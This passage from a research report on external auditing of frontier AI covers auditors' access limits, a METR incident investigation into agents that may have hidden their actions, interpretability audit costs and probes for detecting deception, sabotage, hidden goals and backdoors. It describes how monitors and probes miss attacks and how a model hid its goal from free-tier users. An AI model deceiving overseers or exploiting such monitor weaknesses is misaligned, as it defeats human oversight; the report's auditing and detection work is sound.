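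Critics have mostly complained about access, not computing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that the lab's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff members Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce will give a complete, unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see those results.

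EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month safety pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did, in which case more computing power would help little.

### Access, people and time

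The Hugging Face investigation had limits that money could do little about. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The omitted questions are probably the ones for which an auditor would most want interpretability, because transcripts of a single incident can't answer them.

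The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was an understandable security measure, but it meant that investigators couldn't patch or probe the model, whatever their budget. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI could perhaps have allowed this securely by keeping a copy on an isolated machine for investigators.

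The team also had little time. The original plan was a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. The team had about 285 transcripts for the first four days, and OpenAI shared the largest set, of 1,196, only for the last two. The findings changed substantially with each visit, which suggests that a two-day investigation would have missed a lot.

By then the team could process text ten times faster than on the first visit, but checking the results was still slow. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. To read even a thousand pages in 18 person-days, each person would have to read about 56 pages a day, before comparing any of them with the transcripts. METR reports that the agents made errors and poor judgment calls that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and expects that others remain. With more computing, the team could have run a second, independent analysis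 of the same transcripts, which might have caught some of these errors but would also have given the same three people more pages to read.

Tests before a model's release can be even shorter. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them. A natural language autoencoder that took as long to train as the one for Gemma 3 27B would take up half of those three days before anyone could read its output. An auditor could save time by using more chips if the developer had them ready and the auditor's software already worked on the developer's systems.

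Other engagements have had more time but few people. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and two people from METR and Redwood spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both engagements revealed new vulnerabilities, so one or two people can be productive when the task is narrow and they have good access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger efforts, in which six people worked for four months. At $100 an hour and 160 hours a month, their labor would cost about $384,000, which is roughly what METR's three investigators used in model credits in six days. An evaluator with tens of millions of dollars could pay for many such teams, so qualified people are probably scarcer than the money to pay them.

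In *The situation we are in*, haggstrom quotes a statement, apparently from inside METR, that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced". The tasks it says they are struggling with include building benchmarks fast enough, reading developers' safety claims and running all the assessments that companies and governments request. More chips would help them run assessments but would do little to help them read safety claims.

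Embedding evaluators will increase the demand for their time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Serious harm can also happen while a company uses a model internally, before release. An auditor who accepts this has to examine several checkpoints of each model. Reusing dictionaries would limit the extra computing, but someone would still have to interpret what changed at each checkpoint.

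### Cotra's argument

Even if an auditor had the access, staff and chips, it wouldn't be clear what result should count as a pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra was one of the three Hugging Face investigators but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Cotra notes that AI companies don't make precise, structured claims about whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, so outsiders have no such claims to confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. They should form hypotheses about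 the risk, test them in many ways, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

She expects publication to help in three ways. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they now learn about mostly from public documents that rarely have enough detail. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company staff do from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

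If she is right, nobody can yet say how much computing is enough for an audit. An auditor can estimate the cost of a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents to within a factor of about two, but there is no agreement on which findings from it would clear a model. A fixed allowance of GPU-hours would suit a standard test procedure better than open-ended research, where one surprising result can justify ten more experiments. It may make more sense to let auditors request computing as they go, as METR did with its rate limits.

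Her argument applies less to compliance audits, which don't depend on knowing how good a company's tests are. Some claims have also become more specific since she wrote. OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess four statements, including that training did not reward subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. These are much closer to claims an outsider can test, though Apollo and OpenAI would still have to agree on what evidence is enough.

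Publishing the evidence is the harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. OpenAI limited the public Hugging Face report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over a hundred.

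Evidence from inside a model would probably be even harder to publish. Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible. Her team published its methods but not its prompts or code.

### When the developer supplies the computing

METR doesn't take payment for its assessments. It says it is funded by donations, while AI companies provide access and tokens. Beth Barnes of METR says it is open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, but not from senior decision-makers, and that these donations must stay below half of its funding. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without payment.

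AVERI, another auditing nonprofit, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When asked whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, AVERI's Miles Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for it. He has mentioned pooled industry funding as one way to pay for auditing on a larger scale.

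Critics don't think such rules are enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the details of METR's access, but better access doesn't address his concerns about personal ties or Anthropic's power to end the arrangement.

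Free credits are probably less corrupting than fees, because they don't pay anyone's salary. But a developer who supplies the computing can decide how much the auditor gets and what the auditor can run. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis until the company gave the team a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. OpenAI was helpful, as METR acknowledges, but a less helpful developer could slow an investigation without refusing any requests.

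Disclosure would make this easier to notice. Transluce plans to report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Evaluators could do the same for GPU-hours. Developers might object, since Anthropic lists information about computing as an example of commercially sensitive material.

The model used for the analysis may also bias an audit. METR's team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence from the Hugging Face incident, and some of the agents in that incident ran on the same model. METR warns that its analysis agents' biases probably coloured its impressions. As a check, an open-weight model from another company could reread a sample of the transcripts. If it ran on the developer's own machines, the transcripts would not have to leave the developer's premises.

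METR says that while drafting the Hugging Face report, its researchers worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected some of their judgment calls about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator who needs an invitation has the same worry, and paying for its computing wouldn't remove it. A legal right of access would reduce the worry. Illinois will give auditors this right from 2028, though the developer will still hire the auditor.

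## What would an internal audit of a trillion-parameter model cost, and which auditors could afford it?

No auditor appears to have published the full cost of an internal audit of a frontier model, but enough prices are public to estimate it for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The totals below are this report's own estimates, based on published settings and stated assumptions. They exclude behavioural testing, which an auditor would do anyway.

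### The model

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters (32.6 billion active for each token), 61 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers. The main training run covered 15.5 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, that took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 2.1 million GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting the chips would cost about $5.8 million, not counting experiments or later reinforcement learning.

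Two of Moonshot's design choices make Kimi K2 cheaper to audit. In small-scale tests, adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed made the model more accurate for the same compute, so K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them, plus one shared expert, for each token. The extra experts take up more memory but hardly change the compute needed to record activations or train dictionaries. Moonshot also gave K2 64 attention heads, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. According to Kimi Team, using 128 would have raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83%, which matters for audits that process long records of agents' work.

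### The assumptions

The bill has three cases. In the low case, the auditor trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about a million latents on a single layer. The middle case has one for each of the 61 layers. In the high case, all 61 dictionaries are 100 times wider and the auditor trains them on 100 times more text. The other assumptions are:

- **Chips.** H100s cost $2.74 an hour and run at 40% of peak. For running Kimi K2 itself, the bill uses the speed Goodfire measured, 14,000 tokens a second on an eight-chip server, which makes 3 billion tokens cost about 480 GPU-hours.
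- **Storage.** A terabyte costs $20 a month, roughly what large cloud firms charge. The auditor keeps activations for a month in the low case and two weeks in the middle case. In the high case they go straight into training.
- **Labels.** A million latents cost $750 to label, with the fuller scoring test.
- **Tests.** The auditor studies 50 behaviours, with 100 pairs of 1,000-token prompts for each and 1,024 exact patches per pair, and runs the dictionaries over a million 2,000-token transcripts. The low case has ten behaviours and 100,000 transcripts.
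- **Trial and failed runs.** These add half as much again to all chip time except labelling. This is a guess.
- **Staff.** People cost $100 an hour. The low case needs two people for a month, the middle case six people for four months, and the high case twenty people for a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | $1,300 | $9,200 | $920,000 |
| Training dictionaries | $500 | $31,000 | $314 million |
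| Storage | $700 | $20,000 | – |
| Labels | $800 | $48,000 | $4.8 million |
| Tests and transcripts | $500 | $6,600 | $350,000 |
| Trial and failed runs | $1,200 | $24,000 | $158 million |
| Staff | $32,000 | $384,000 | $3.8 million |
| Total | $37,000 | $520,000 | $480 million |
| Chip time (without labelling) relative to Kimi K2's training | 0.06% | 1.2% | 82 times |

### How the middle case adds up

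Training a million-latent SAE on 3 billion tokens takes about 190 GPU-hours, so training 61 of them takes about 11,500 GPU-hours. One run of the model could in principle supply the activations from every layer, but each server would then have to save about 12 gigabytes per second. Saving nine layers at a time reduces this to 1.8 gigabytes per second but requires seven runs. With ten servers, recording the activations would take about two days and training the SAEs another six.

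The activations for all 61 layers would fill about 2 petabytes and cost $40,000 a month to store, while repeating the seven recording runs costs $9,200. An auditor should therefore train on the activations from each batch of layers, delete them, and run the model again if something needs redoing. For a single layer, storing the activations for a month is cheaper, at $660 compared with $1,300 for another run.

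Staff costs make up nearly three-quarters of the middle total, and $100 an hour is probably low for people who can do this work. Some of their time would go into building a recording system like Goodfire's. Goodfire later built its steering tools on top of that system, so this work would also help with the tests.

The allowance for failed runs is the least certain figure in the cost estimate. An auditor can reduce the risk of failure by testing on a smaller model first. Kimi Team describes doing this before its main training run, when a 53-billion-parameter test model showed attention scores growing out of control. After a fix, the full run finished with no spikes in its error.

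H100 prices have risen since October, reaching $2.95 an hour in late November according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), but this would add only about $9,000 to the middle case. Needing a different chip would matter more. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up 1,040 gigabytes, and eight H100s hold only 640. Goodfire fitted the model on eight chips, so Goodfire must have used chips with more memory or stored the parameters in fewer bits. Eight H200s would hold the one-byte version, but EconoTimes lists them at $6.88 an hour each, which raises the cost of one recording run from $1,300 to $3,300. Newer B200s cost $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as H100s for a little over twice the arithmetic speed, so H100s are still better value for work that fits on them.

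### Why the high case is so expensive

Making a dictionary 100 times wider and training it on 100 times more tokens multiplies the training compute by 10,000. The extra tokens may well be necessary. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope used 16 billion tokens for its million-latent SAEs. If the number of tokens needed rises with the number of latents, M, as M^0.65, as OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 suggest, an SAE with 100 million latents would need about 320 billion tokens, close to the 300 billion assumed here.

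Each of these dictionaries would have 1.5 trillion parameters, more than Kimi K2. Training all 61 would take about 115 million GPU-hours, or 48 days on 100,000 H100s. The training would use 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold for a frontier model in the American laws. Running all the dictionaries on a transcript would then take about 1,400 times as much arithmetic per token as running the model.

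Code that skips multiplications by zero could cut the training compute by up to a factor of six. The high case would then cost about $89 million.

### Which auditors could pay?

| | Amount | Middle-case audits it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low case** | $37,000 | – |
| METR's model credits for the Hugging Face investigation | About $400,000 | Less than one |
| **Middle case** | $520,000 | 1 |
| Maximum first fine for skipping an Illinois audit | $1 million | 2 |
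| Chips for Kimi K2's main training run | $5.8 million | 11 |
| European AI Office tender, 2025 | About €9 million | About 20 |
| American testing centre, 2024 | Up to $10 million | 19 |
| METR's new commitments, 2026 | About $71 million | 136 |
| Britain's AI institute, initial funding, 2023 | £100 million | Over 200 |
| **High case** | $480 million | – |

A university group or a small nonprofit could pay for the low case. METR and the public institutes could afford the middle case, which would fit easily within the reported $10 million cost of a rigorous two-month study. A small evaluator with a $1 million yearly budget could perhaps afford one middle-case audit, if it did little else.

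If each of the six companies in the White House accord trained two new base models a year, auditing all twelve at the middle level would cost about $6.3 million a year. METR's funding commitments could cover that for eleven years, but only if METR dropped all its other work. Staffing the audits would be harder than funding them, because twelve audits that each took six people four months would require the equivalent of 24 full-time researchers.

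None of these auditors could afford the high case without the more efficient code. Even with that code, it would cost more than all of METR's new commitments, though Britain's initial funding might have covered one such audit. A developer would also have little reason to pay for it, since the dictionaries for a model like Kimi K2 would cost far more than the model did.

### What moves the total most

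| Change to the middle case | New total |
|---|---|
| H100s at $2.95 an hour | $530,000 |
| Half the assumed utilization for dictionaries and labels | $620,000 |
| 16 billion tokens instead of 3 billion | $870,000 |
| Twice as much staff time | $910,000 |
| A cross-layer transcoder as well | $1.3 million |
| Dictionaries 10 times wider, with tokens rising as M^0.65 | $3.2 million |
| Dictionaries 100 times wider, with the same 3 billion tokens | $10 million |
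| Dictionaries 100 times wider, with tokens rising as M^0.65 | $100 million |

Dictionary width affects the total far more than any other assumption, and about nine-tenths of its effect at the wide end comes from the additional text. The last row costs much less than the high case because it starts from 3 billion tokens and reaches only 60 billion. Most of the other assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two without pushing the total above a million dollars.

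The figure for the cross-layer transcoder is the least certain in the table. Training one with a million latents per layer and no special code would take about 183,000 GPU-hours, or $500,000 before the allowance for failed runs. It would have 14.7 trillion parameters, and training would need nearly 1,500 H100s for memory alone. If training ran as far below the theoretical speed as it did for the academic transcoder for Llama-3.2 1B, it would add about $4 million to the bill instead of $750,000. But code that skips zeros could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to 30. An auditor should time a small version before agreeing to a budget.

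### Models whose size is secret

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their best models, so an outsider can't calculate what auditing them would cost. But the cost in the middle case isn't very sensitive to size. A model with twice as many layers and activations twice as long would have about eight times as many active parameters. With dictionaries widened in proportion, its audit would cost about $1.3 million. An auditor who applied for a grant of $1.5 million before learning the model's dimensions would probably have enough, unless the developer had changed the architecture in a way that broke the tools.

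Kimi K2's successor is a more realistic test. Moonshot's model page for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 93 layers. Each activation has 7,168 numbers, as in Kimi K2. On the same assumptions, chips, storage and labels for the middle case cost about $268,000, nearly twice as much as for Kimi K2. With the same staff, the total rises by only a quarter, to $650,000. Memory needs could raise the cost further, because the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, slightly more than two H100 servers can hold.

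The dictionaries for Kimi K2 wouldn't work on Kimi K3, even though the activations are the same length. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 as a new model with a different architecture, in which 69 of the 93 layers use a new kind of attention, so there is no reason to expect a given direction in the activations to mean the same thing in both models. The auditor would also have to adapt the recording software. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the auditor could probably fine-tune the old dictionaries, because it shares a base model with Kimi K2.

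In the middle case, an auditor who could reuse existing dictionaries and their labels would save about $129,000, including the cost of failed runs. The audit would still cost about $394,000, almost entirely for labor. In the high case, reuse would save nearly the whole bill.

### What a cheap dictionary could miss

The middle case is affordable partly because its dictionaries are coarse. If about 100 latents are active on each token, the average latent in a million-latent dictionary is active once every 10,000 tokens. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens is 10,000 times rarer than that, and the 3 billion recorded tokens would contain only about 30 examples. Some latents are much rarer than average, so the SAE could still learn the concept, but an auditor couldn't rely on it. Even in the high case, the SAE might not learn the concept. It would see about 3,000 examples, but the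 average latent would be active once every million tokens, so the concept would still be 100 times rarer than average.

Choosing the text is a much cheaper way to improve the odds. Suppose the auditor replaces 1% of the 3 billion tokens with transcripts of situations in which the concept might matter, such as a model finding a flaw in its own monitoring. If the concept appears there once every 1,000 tokens, the SAE gets 30,000 examples, ten times as many as in the high case. Recording those 30 million tokens costs about $13. Collecting or writing them would cost much more, and the auditor has to guess the right situations in advance, which is a weakness when the aim is to find something nobody has thought of.

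So an auditor can afford a dictionary for every layer, but at this price, failing to find a latent for deception would be weak evidence. A wider dictionary would make that evidence somewhat stronger, but the cost would rise much faster than the auditor's confidence. Since SAEs added little on average in the AuditBench comparisons, an auditor with $520,000 might reasonably start with the low case and spend most of the rest on people and tests.

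### Who should build the tools?

The developer is in the best position to build these tools. It has the weights, the chips and engineers who know the model, and it can save activations from text the model is already processing. One set of tools could also serve every outside auditor, whereas three auditors working separately would each spend $129,000 to build much the same thing. For Kimi K2, $129,000 is about 2% of what it would cost to rent the chips for the main training run.

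An auditor who used the developer's dictionary would be relying on a tool made by the company under examination. The developer could make the dictionary less useful without tampering with it. It could train the dictionary on ordinary web text that never includes the situations an auditor worries about, or choose settings that give a good average reconstruction but lose rare concepts.

Both problems seem manageable if the auditor chooses part of the text and checks a sample of the work. Recording activations from two layers in one run and training a new SAE on each takes about 860 GPU-hours, or $2,300. The new SAEs' latents won't match the developer's one to one, but the auditor can compare how well both sets of SAEs reconstruct activations on texts the developer hasn't seen, and whether the same passages activate latents with similar meanings. The developer could then pay for the chips without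 taking control of what the tools are built to detect.

Open models allow a third arrangement, in which an outside lab builds the tools and gives them away. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs that the company released for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire trained one on a custom set of reasoning problems, which it also released, and the other on a public mathematics dataset. Any auditor of R1 can use the SAEs without paying for training. A public SAE for a closed model would be useless to anyone without access to the model's activations, so auditors would have to use a shared SAE on the developer's machines.

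The White House accord, as Stan describes it, doesn't settle who pays for such tools. But the internal safety team that each company has promised to form would be the natural group to build them, and the promised timeline for technical safety controls would be a good place to include something auditors can use.

### Reserving a share of computing for safety

Several proposals would set aside part of a company's computing for safety, and this could also be used for audit tools. In an early example, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then to safety over four years. Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computing this was, and that a fixed amount could become a quite small share as computing use grew exponentially. If a company's capacity tripled every year, for instance, 20%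 of its 2023 capacity would be less than 1% of its capacity three years later.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ties the share to capability instead. The ECI is Epoch AI's index of model capability, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd puts safety at 20% to 30% or more of a plant's capital costs. For the trigger, ptd compares the worst nuclear disaster, with about $700 billion in damage, with the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles every five points. On those numbers, AI would become as dangerous as nuclear power after another 34 to 39 points, or at around 205. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. A share of a power plant's construction cost also says little about how much safety research a chip-hour can buy, so the 25% is better read as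 an opening bid than as an estimate of need.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has focused on limiting the rest of the computing. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked in an open letter for ways to pace AI development, meaning to delay when models reach a given level of capability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in early August with tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. In November, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should first report how they divide their computing and let outside auditors verify the reports. Otherwise a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

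*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a numerical plan for shifting computing away from capability research. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of computing it uses for research that makes models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect this delay alone to prevent an AI takeover, and want companies and governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

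Under the plan, companies would log and classify every job on their chips. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could exceed the 4% safety share that their example company starts with, so an auditor might not be able to tell whether a small share was real.

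Interpretability would also be hard to classify. Dean and Larsen count any work that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. A dictionary that auditors use to look for deception would presumably count as safety work, but the classification would be much less clear if the developer then used it to debug its next training run, as Goodfire's tools help OpenAI do.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether a lab should take computing for safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. If customers gain a lot when the lab reaches the end of the takeoff, the lab should take the computing only from customers.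 Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well. In the baseline, shifting customers' computing to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower.

Those probabilities depend on how much safety each unit of computing adds, which nobody has measured. A more useful result for auditing is that, under the simple rules Gan tested, committing a share of computing to safety before anyone knows which methods will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This supports reserving computing for audits now, even though auditors disagree about which interpretability tools are worth using.

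Any of these shares would easily cover the middle case. Suppose a company's total computing in a year is ten times what Kimi K2's main training run took, or about 21 million GPU-hours. A 4% share would cover the chip time for more than 30 middle-case audits, and a 25% share would cover about 200, not counting labelling. The high case would take all of the company's computing for eight years.

But a share for safety research helps outside auditors only if the company gives them some of it. A narrower rule could reserve perhaps 2% of each model's training compute for outside auditors. For Kimi K2, that would be 42,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly what the middle case needs, including labelling.

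## Which cheap checks can screen a model first, and how much do they miss?

No auditor can study every transcript closely, and few could spend $520,000 on every model. A screen is a cheap first check used to decide which cases get an expensive one. Its detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. An auditor can usually raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate.

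A high AUROC can hide this problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work in AI agents' records reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified records at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

### Reading one layer with a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b,

where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b an offset. To score a whole transcript, the simplest version averages over its tokens. This takes d multiplications and d additions, or 2d FLOPs per token, while running the model takes about 2N. For Llama-3.3 70B, that is 16,384 FLOPs compared with 140 billion, or about one part in 8.5 million. Scoring a million transcripts of 2,000 tokens takes less than a tenth of a second of an H100's arithmetic. Moving the data takes longer, because the activations fill about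 33 terabytes.

The probe is this cheap only if somebody already has the activations. Otherwise the auditor has to pay the $530 per million to run the model. For the same money, a text model of the same size could read the transcripts and give a one-word verdict on each.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used prompts written by GPT-4o for training and other material, including medical notes and mental-health conversations, for testing. The average AUROC was above 0.91. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. Adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe significantly,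 and with more examples it outperformed the best monitor that used only a prompt.

Some of the probe's mistakes were crude. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language, as in "responsible money laundering", could make it miss conversations it should have flagged. The probe classifies the situation rather than the model's conduct, so an auditor could use it to choose conversations to examine but not to decide whether the model did anything wrong.

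### Longer texts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

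| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
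| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. (For the disguised attacks, another model had rewritten each request as a story.)

The first probe fails on long prompts because a 100-token request hardly changes an average over 900,000 tokens. A probe that uses the highest moving average instead finds nearly all the long attacks. But it raised false alarms on 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, because a long text has many chances to produce one high score. The windowed attention probe largely avoids both problems. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

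Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. These probes are meant to detect misuse by users rather than flaws in the model, but an auditor who uses a simple averaging probe on long agent records should expect the same failure.

### Lies and sabotage

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety lab, report the strongest recent results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the speaker has reason to believe is false. To check an AI agent, they insert a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's score when the agent's answer is "Yes" with its score when the answer is "No". Their more complex probes read many tokens from six layers at once.

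The probes were tested on agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly above the best text monitor's 0.977. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor running on Kimi K3 did. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and seeing the reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

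Another test used eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. A denial looks the same whether it is true or false, so no text monitor can judge it from the transcript alone. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, just over 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the last. However, using each model's word probabilities to compare how likely it was to admit or deny having lied worked about as well and needed no activations. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

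One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. When a free-tier user asked the same question, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no better than chance, so an auditor who posed only as a free user would have cleared the model. The model had learned to behave normally with free users, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role it may not "believe" it has the goal.

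The inserted question and its two answers add perhaps 40 tokens, which increases the compute needed to run the model over a 2,000-token transcript by about 2%. But the auditor has to be able to run the model, because activations saved earlier don't include its response to the question.

*AgentDecept* used a probe that needs no access to the audited model. The paper replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. This would suit an auditor who has only transcripts, but such a probe can't reveal information that Gemini had and left out of them.

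Probes also need rechecking when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that a probe whose alarm threshold gave 5% false alarms on the old version still ranks prompts in much the same order on the new version, but the same threshold no longer gives the same false-alarm rate. The threshold needed to keep that rate moved less after updates to a chat-trained model than after updates to a base model. An auditor can probably reset the threshold by scoring a fresh set of harmless transcripts, which takes little compute.

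### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors can also look for what a round of training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with unrelated web text:

1. Run both versions of the model on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the old activation from the new one and average the differences at each of the five positions.
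3. Translate the averages into words, and add them to the new model's activations to exaggerate whatever the training taught it.
4. Give the results to an AI agent, which guesses what the training was for.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words include "culinary" and the exaggerated answers turn into recipes. Across 33 models with planted training aims, the agent identified the broad aim of 91% when it could also ask the models five questions. An agent that could only ask questions identified the broad aim of 39%, even with 50 questions.

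On Llama-3.3 70B, the first step would cost about three cents. Holding both versions in memory takes four H100s, so an hour's work would cost about $11, plus the agent's fees. But the check may not work on ordinary models, because the traces seem to come from training on a single narrow subject. They mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in unrelated text, and when half the text was unrelated, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad aim. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to frontier models, whose training covers many subjects.

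*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates such differences into sentences. For most models trained to keep a word secret, the sentences included the word. The difference often appeared at the tokens that introduce the assistant, where the activations are the same for every prompt, so the auditor didn't have to find the right question or have the model generate any text. Translators trained on the original models also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

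Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, are a harder case. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several in a 4-billion-parameter model and compared three ways of finding them. The first was the activation method above. The second, *Diff Mining* (2026), needs only the two versions' output scores and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. The third finds the directions in which the weights changed most and translates those into words, without running the model on any text.

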